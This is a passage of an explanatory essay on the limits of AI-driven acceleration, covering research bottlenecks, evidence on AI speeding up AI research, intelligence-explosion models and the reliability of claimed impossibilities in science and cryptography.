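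Money also limits who can run such searches, but this limit is loosening. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold annual drop, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### Weak links

Economists describe the same problem with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, which measures how easily people can replace one kind of work with another. If one kind becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about *σ*% more of it relative to the other. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, while left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because an extra left shoe is no use without another right one.

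Let *T* be the amount of thinking that goes into a research project and *E* the amount of experiment, each equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, a standard formula for the output is

*Y* = (½*T*^*r* + ½*E*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

When *σ* is exactly 1, this becomes √(*TE*). The table shows the output if thinking increases while experiments stay the same.

| Elasticity *σ* | Output with ten times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
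|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No maximum |
| 2 | 4.3 | No maximum |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments (*σ*) is below 1, experiments are what economists call a weak link, and output has a ceiling no matter how much thinking is done. There is no such ceiling when *σ* is 1 or higher, so a modest disagreement about its value can lead to a very large one about what superintelligence could do.

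*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models growth across a whole economy. When tasks substitute poorly for one another, the ones that machines do well become so cheap that they make up a shrinking share of spending, and the tasks that are hard to improve hold back growth. Farming, for example, employed over a third of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, so another doubling of farm productivity would do little for the economy as a whole. The paper also shows that growth could become explosive if machines took over every task, including all research.

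In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use the history of American automation to estimate AI's effect on growth. In their model, growth speeds up, but only gradually. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They identify weak links, the tasks that hold back total output, as a key reason. But the estimate relies on past automation, which has always left many tasks to people. An AI that could do nearly everything would leave far fewer weak links, and nobody has data on an economy like that.

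### How bottlenecks attract effort

The table of elasticities holds experiments constant, so it omits an important gain from moving scientists to experimental work. Suppose a laboratory has five scientists who think and five who run experiments, and neither kind of work can replace the other. If AI takes over the thinking, the first row of the table implies no gain. But the five thinkers can now run experiments too, which doubles the number the laboratory runs. Amdahl's law also gives a doubling, since half of the work now takes none of the scientists' time.

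Removing a bottleneck also becomes more valuable as everything else gets faster. In the twelve-year programme, halving the time spent on trials makes the whole programme 1.41 times as fast. Once discovery is instant, halving trial time makes the programme 1.78 times as fast. Investors and officials then have more reason to work on trials, and new efforts to reform and simulate them suggest that some already recognise this. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about jobs, arguing that tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

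Sometimes a new method replaces a whole stage of a project. Biologists used to spend months or years measuring the shape of a single protein, and for many purposes they can now look up AlphaFold's prediction instead. Someone who estimated the time by adding up the laboratory steps would not have foreseen this.

Moving effort to a bottleneck helps only if more effort can speed it up. In a clinical trial, for example, extra staff can recruit patients faster, but they can't make a disease develop sooner.

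### What scientists report

The best recent evidence that bottlenecks move comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and over 2,600 specialised scientific models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Saving that much time in a 40-hour week would let them do about 1.2 times as much as before.

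About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck shifts downstream to physical experiments and validation. Hall's news report, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise describes AI as less helpful in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the kinds of work AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

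We would expect a growing backlog if ideas had become easier to generate but tests had not become easier to run. The backlog may be useful, because a scientist with time to test five hypotheses can pick better ones from 50 than from ten, and so may learn more from each experiment. That depends on how well scientists choose, and the same survey found a tilt towards safer questions. The survey also relied on scientists' own impressions and had no comparison group of scientists working without AI.

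Scientists may not be using AI where it would help most. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. If experiments set the pace of a project, faster reading will shorten the project only if it leads to better experiments. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

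### Is AI research limited by computing power?

AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine, because its experiments run on computers and need no patients, but they do need chips. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train models to find out whether it works, and a company has to divide limited computing power among all its researchers' ideas.

The most direct evidence of how fast this research is going comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck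 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the trend includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is much easier to see with Anthropic's unreleased models than with public ones alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. Mowshowitz adds that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding most relevant to limits.

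If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, sets out why:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose computing power used to supply 40% of the progress and better methods 60%. To double the total without buying chips any faster, researchers have to improve their methods (2 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
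2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to be four to nine times as productive.
3. The easiest improvements go first. After several months of faster progress the remaining ones are harder, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which agrees with her result, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The AI of that time was far weaker, so the experiment casts doubt on the self-reports rather than on the speed-up.

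Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice the labour if computing power also doubles. Once Tadepalli counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used to run experiments. Figures for how much computing power Anthropic used for experiments each month would do much to settle the question.

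The two sides agree that experiments need computing power. They have yet to settle how far better researchers can make up for a shortage by choosing experiments well or running them on smaller models. If the elasticity were 0.5, with equal weights, no amount of AI labour could more than double the rate at which methods improve unless the supply of computing power for experiments also grew faster. Cotra's first step puts the increase at two to three times, so the strictest version of the bottleneck argument fits the evidence only if that supply did grow. Computing power is a resource limit in any case, but its supply is slow to expand because chip factories take years to build. If it is the bottleneck, governments could also slow AI research by restricting it, and Tadepalli counts the result in favour of such rules.

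*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes disagreement among experts about where the growing use of AI in research would lead. Some observers saw it as a sign that full automation was on its way, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### The time round the loop

In some models of an intelligence explosion, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally, and such models have failed before. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026, whereas the actual population is a little over eight billion.

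Ord shows that these models leave out something that matters long before infinity. They treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds: researchers or AI systems design a better system, train it, and then use it to design the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Each round adds only a finite amount of capability, so capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. That requires

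*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + …

to have a finite total, where *T*₁ is the length of the first round, *T*₂ of the second, and so on. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. If the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, they still get shorter and shorter, but the total has no limit, and capability stays finite for ever.

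If every round takes at least some minimum time, even a second, then infinite growth in a finite time is impossible, however much each round achieves. If the rounds get shorter fast enough, even tiny gains are enough, provided that their sum has no limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as rewriting the software through which a model uses its tools. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out soon unless the slower loops also continue.

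Amdahl's law applies within each round. Suppose a round takes 180 days, half for research and half for a training run. Infinitely fast researchers would cut it to 90 days, and any further cut would require faster training. They might well achieve that, since AI can improve training methods too, but each improvement would still leave some training time for the next to reduce.

A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but progress can still be fast. If each generation took a month and was 50% more capable than the last, capability would grow about 130-fold in a year. Ord sketches a plausible course in which growth speeds up while AI takes over the research, settles at a fast but steady percentage rate once generations can't get any shorter, and levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

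Progress could also slow because each improvement achieves less than the last. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argued in 2018 that chess programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. If AI design follows the same pattern, there will be no explosion. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Measured by the odds of beating a given opponent, the same programs improved exponentially, so the shape of the curve depends partly on the scale. Thorstad's evidence from chip-making avoids this problem by measuring the research needed to meet a fixed goal, doubling chip capacity on schedule, which grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. AI could increase research labour by far more than that, which would help if a shortage of labour is what limits progress.

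Companies can measure generation time in days without having to agree on what intelligence is. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report it separately for the main training run and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

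## How far to rely on a limit

Once we know which limit a project depends on, we have to decide how far to rely on it. Suppose a code is secure only while an unproved conjecture holds, and the conjecture has a 5% chance of failing each year. The chance that it holds for ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a plan that depends on it for that long has about a 40% chance of failing.

A forecaster who is asked whether the code will last can fairly answer "probably". A hospital that must keep its patients' records secret for ten years needs a much better answer. If the limit fails with probability *p*, the failure would cost *L*, and a precaution that prevents the loss costs *C*, then the precaution is worth buying when

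*pL* > *C*.

If the loss from a failure would be a thousand times the cost of the precaution, the hospital should take the precaution unless the chance of failure is below one in a thousand.

The Paris Academy of Sciences wanted proof before calling it impossible to square the circle, but it stopped reading attempts on strong likelihood alone. Squaring the circle means constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, and people had tried to do it for centuries. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, quotes a remark in the Academy's memoirs of 1701 that mathematicians would long since have called this impossible if they had been willing to go by strong likelihood without proof. Attempts kept arriving, and in May 1775 the Academy voted to stop reading them, although there was no proof until Ferdinand Lindemann supplied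 one in 1882. Strong likelihood was enough to decide how academicians should spend their time, because a mistake would have done little harm. Anyone with a correct construction could have published it elsewhere.

### Who pays for each mistake

People can trust a limit that doesn't hold or dismiss one that does. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a deadly case of misplaced trust. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached people who had no part in the calculation, including residents of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fisherman, whom it killed.

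Misplaced trust in a limit can also deprive people of a benefit. If a drug company wrongly believes that no molecule could treat a disease, it won't look for one, and patients go without a treatment.

When people dismiss a real limit, those who believe them often bear the loss. The American Physical Society's 2003 statement *Perpetual Motion Machines* condemns attempts to defraud the public with supposed sources of unlimited energy. Bob Park, the society's spokesman, said that some people still raise "scads of money" this way, and the society reported that a judge had quoted an earlier version of the statement when ruling against one of them. A health ministry could make a similar mistake in good faith. If it cancelled a ten-year drug trial because it expected AI to predict the result, and the prediction never came, patients would wait ten years longer for an answer.

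### Two supports instead of one

The hospital could encrypt every record twice, with methods that rely on different conjectures, so that a thief would have to break both. If each conjecture has a 40% chance of failing within ten years and the failures are independent, both fail with a chance of 0.4², or 16%. If the hospital also replaces a broken method within the year, the records are exposed only when both methods fail in the same year. That has a chance of 0.25% a year, or 2.5% over ten years. (Replacement protects only records that nobody has already copied.)

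| What the plan rests on | Chance of failure within ten years |
|---|---|
| One assumption | 40% |
| Two assumptions, both of which must hold | 64% |
| Two independent assumptions, either of which is enough | 16% |
| The same, with a broken one replaced within the year | 2.5% |
| Two assumptions, either of which is enough, with a fifth of the risk shared | 20% |
| The same, with a broken one replaced within the year | 11% |

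In the last two rows, one of the five percentage points of annual risk comes from a cause that would break both methods at once, such as a new mathematical technique. Even this small overlap removes much of the benefit of replacing a broken method promptly.

The supports for a limit are seldom independent of each other. If the three hardness conjectures that AI models disproved in October 2026 had each had a separate 5% chance of failing in any year, the chance of losing all three in a given month would have been about one in 13 million. But people believed all three for much the same reason, which was that many researchers had looked for faster methods and failed. When much stronger AI mathematicians arrived, they tested all three beliefs at the same time.

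It helps to support a limit with different kinds of argument. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists had to show that it would not make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Ord and colleagues describe three layers in the safety analysis. First, several theories implied that any such black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it didn't evaporate, it should at least keep its electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth long ago without destroying it. Third, if both of those arguments were wrong, any black hole able to eat the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The third argument rests largely on observations of stars, so a mistake about evaporation would not undermine it.

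### When the argument itself is wrong

An expert who calls something impossible means that it is impossible if the argument is right. Let *X* be the event and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the total chance is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues think a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny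 as the leading ones.

For the same reason, extremely small probabilities deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance of a black hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger that we can learn almost nothing about the real risk from that figure.

But a flaw in the argument doesn't make its conclusion false. An earlier American collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth having survived so far, but if it hadn't, nobody would be here to observe that. After allowing for this, they still put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

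A computer-checked proof is very unlikely to contain a logical mistake. Someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes the task, and most of the remaining risk is in that judgment.

### Experts who were wrong

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a British scientific meeting that hopes of power from atoms were "moonshine". His claim was more qualified than the legend suggests, according to the Times report of the speech, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it had brought, but nearly all of them missed, so on average "these processes" were a poor source of energy. That was correct, and Europhysics News (2011) agrees that it holds for a single reaction. But Rutherford also dismissed anyone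 who looked for power in the transformation of atoms, including by methods that nobody had tried. Two days later, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) in New Zealand left out his qualifications and reported only that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

Leo Szilard recalls in *England 1933* that he was walking through London that autumn, thinking about Rutherford's remark, when he saw how a chain reaction might work. If a neutron splits a nucleus and releases two more neutrons, they can split two more nuclei, and the reaction can continue without anyone firing more particles. Scientists found evidence in 1938 that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, and a reactor produced electricity in 1951. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal Nature's account of the same meeting, had already offered a clue by predicting that the neutron would prove a very powerful tool for research.

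Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw the danger of atomic weapons and deliberately played down the prospect. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid of what the nucleus might release.

Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, supposedly declared that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* finds no authentic source for those words. Kelvin did write, in a December 1896 letter declining to join the Aeronautical Society, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He gave no argument, and the Wright brothers flew seven years later.

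Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is a more worrying mistake, because it was a careful calculation. From the rate at which the Earth loses heat, he calculated that it had been cooling for 20 to 40 million years. It is actually about 4.5 billion years old. The laws of heat he used were sound, but he assumed that the Earth had no internal source of heat and that its interior didn't flow. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the rocks. In 1895 the engineer John Perry challenged the assumption about the interior, pointing out that if it flowed, the Earth could be far older.

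### Limits that survived attack

The Academy's vote of 1775 also covered perpetual motion machines, decades before physicists established that energy is conserved. Inventors have kept trying to build them, but none has ever worked. The American Physical Society reported in 2002 that the US Patent Office had received several applications for such machines in six months.

The speed of light faced a more serious challenge in 2011. Physicists on the OPERA experiment had timed neutrinos over the 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), the neutrinos seemed to travel about 20 parts per million faster than light. After recording over 15,000 of them and spending months looking for a mistake, the team asked other physicists to help find one.

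There were already good reasons for doubt. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 170,000 light-years away arrived within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA appeared to measure, they would have arrived more than three years early. Those neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison wasn't conclusive. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities* (2011) that neutrinos going faster than light would emit pairs of particles, losing about three-quarters of their energy each time. The most energetic ones could not have reached Italy without losing energy this way.

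OPERA repeated the measurement in November with shorter pulses and got the same result. This ruled out one kind of error, but the clocks were the same. ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, had timed only seven neutrinos, all travelling at the speed of light.

The OPERA team then found a badly connected optical cable. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*, report that it had delayed a clock signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the journey seem too short. A smaller clock error had partly hidden the effect. Once the team corrected both errors, the neutrinos' measured speed agreed with the speed of light. The seven neutrinos timed with a separate clock were therefore better evidence than the 15,000 whose timing depended on the faulty cable.

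### What distinguished them beforehand

| Claimed impossibility | Support at the time | Did it cover every method? | Did nature already do it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (1896) | Failed trials | No | Yes, birds fly | Wrong |
| Atomic power (1933) | Measurements of one process | No | Yes, radioactive elements give off heat | Wrong, except about that process |
| Squaring the circle (1775) | Failed attempts | No | Does not apply | Right |
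| Perpetual motion machines (1775) | Failed attempts and some mechanics | No | No | Right |
| Neutrinos faster than light (2011) | A theory tested for a century | Yes | No | Right |

The clearest sign that a claimed limit may be wrong is that something in nature already exceeds it. Birds are heavier than air, so no law of physics could have forbidden flight, and the only open question was whether people could build a machine that could fly. By contrast, nobody has seen anything in nature create energy or travel faster than light.

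Another warning sign is disagreement from a different field. Many geologists thought that the rocks needed far more time to form than Kelvin allowed. By contrast, many unrelated experiments supported relativity in 2011, so an undiscovered fault in one complicated instrument was much more likely than a mistake in all of them.

A record of failure is harder to interpret. The failed attempts to square the circle looked much like the failures that led to the October conjectures, but squaring the circle is impossible and the conjectures were false.

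We can't tell from such cases how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible, because writers collect the embarrassing mistakes and rarely quote the experts who were right.

### Five working rules

It is better to rely on a limit that covers every method, after checking what "every" includes. The Academy also stopped reading proposed methods for dividing any angle into three equal parts, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no ruler-and-compass construction works for every angle. But the theorem assumes an unmarked ruler. Archimedes knew a method that uses two marks on the ruler, so an engineer who needs a third of an angle can add the marks.

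A plan that relies on a limit is safer with a margin. The best general quantum search would cut the work of trying every 256-bit key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still out of reach. A margin doesn't help if the difficulty collapses. For example, doubling the length of an RSA key would make a quantum computer's attack only about eight times as long. After the October results, a post on Computational Complexity suggested a margin for 3SUM too, by assuming only that every method takes at least about *n*^1.5 steps, rather than about *n*². A plan that relied only on this weaker assumption would have survived the new algorithm, which takes *n*^1.9992 steps. The post acknowledges, as a joke, that an AI may eventually break the weaker assumption too.

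Anyone relying on a limit should set a date to review it. The American Physical Society reviews its statements at least every five years, even the one on perpetual motion. That is often enough for a law that has stood since the 1840s, but too slow for a conjecture that ever-stronger AI models are attacking. In the example of the twice-encrypted records, replacing broken methods every year gives a 2.5% chance of failure over ten years, compared with 10% for replacing them every five years and 16% for never replacing them.

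Anyone who relies on a limit should name the observation that would overturn it. For the speed of light in 2011, that observation was neutrinos arriving earlier than light would at two detectors with separate clocks, and ICARUS made the comparison within six months of OPERA's announcement. For a claim that no AI could shorten a ten-year drug trial, it might be an early measurement that had correctly predicted the long-term results of several similar drugs. If nobody can name such an observation, reviewers won't know what evidence to look for.

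Prepare the replacement early. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as a simple inequality. If secrets must stay safe for *x* years, switching to a new method takes *y* years, and the old one will fail in *z* years, there is a problem whenever

*x* + *y* > *z*.

A hospital that needs ten years of secrecy and eight years to switch encryption methods must start 18 years before the old method fails. Since nobody knows *z*, it has to start before there is any sign of trouble. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for methods that could resist quantum computers, and it published the first finished standards in 2024, when no quantum computer could yet break RSA. One of these standards, a signature method called SLH-DSA, doesn't rely on lattices as the others do, so it could survive a breakthrough against them.

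### Unknown physics and unforeseen methods

Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity, and we may be just as ignorant of something today. This is a good reason never to set the probability that a limit fails to zero. But it applies to every limit, so it doesn't help us decide which ones to doubt. New physics can also add limits. In 1850 nobody knew that signals have a maximum speed or that unknown quantum states can't be copied.

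If used without restraint, the argument that "it might find a way" could justify any forecast. If it were enough to predict that AI will cure ageing by 2030, it would also be enough to predict a time machine by 2030, or an unknown obstacle that stops AI progress next year. A forecast needs a reason that favours it over the alternatives. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives such a reason for very fast machine thought, because its case relies only on the switching speed of existing transistors.

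Safety planners face a harder version of the problem, because they have to consider unlikely events. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before they take a warning seriously. An obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. The paper replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That reply is fair only if there is good evidence for those probabilities beyond the fact that people claim them.

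Ord and colleagues give a more general answer. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible way for that to happen, not dropping it seems just as dangerous, so the two risks cancel. Doubt about a limit should therefore change a plan only when someone can describe, even roughly, how the limit might fail. Within weeks of Rutherford's claim, Szilard could describe how it might fail, five years before anyone had evidence that neutrons can split uranium. Watching for such ideas takes little effort, so a safety planner can do it for every limit and save expensive precautions for limits where someone finds one.
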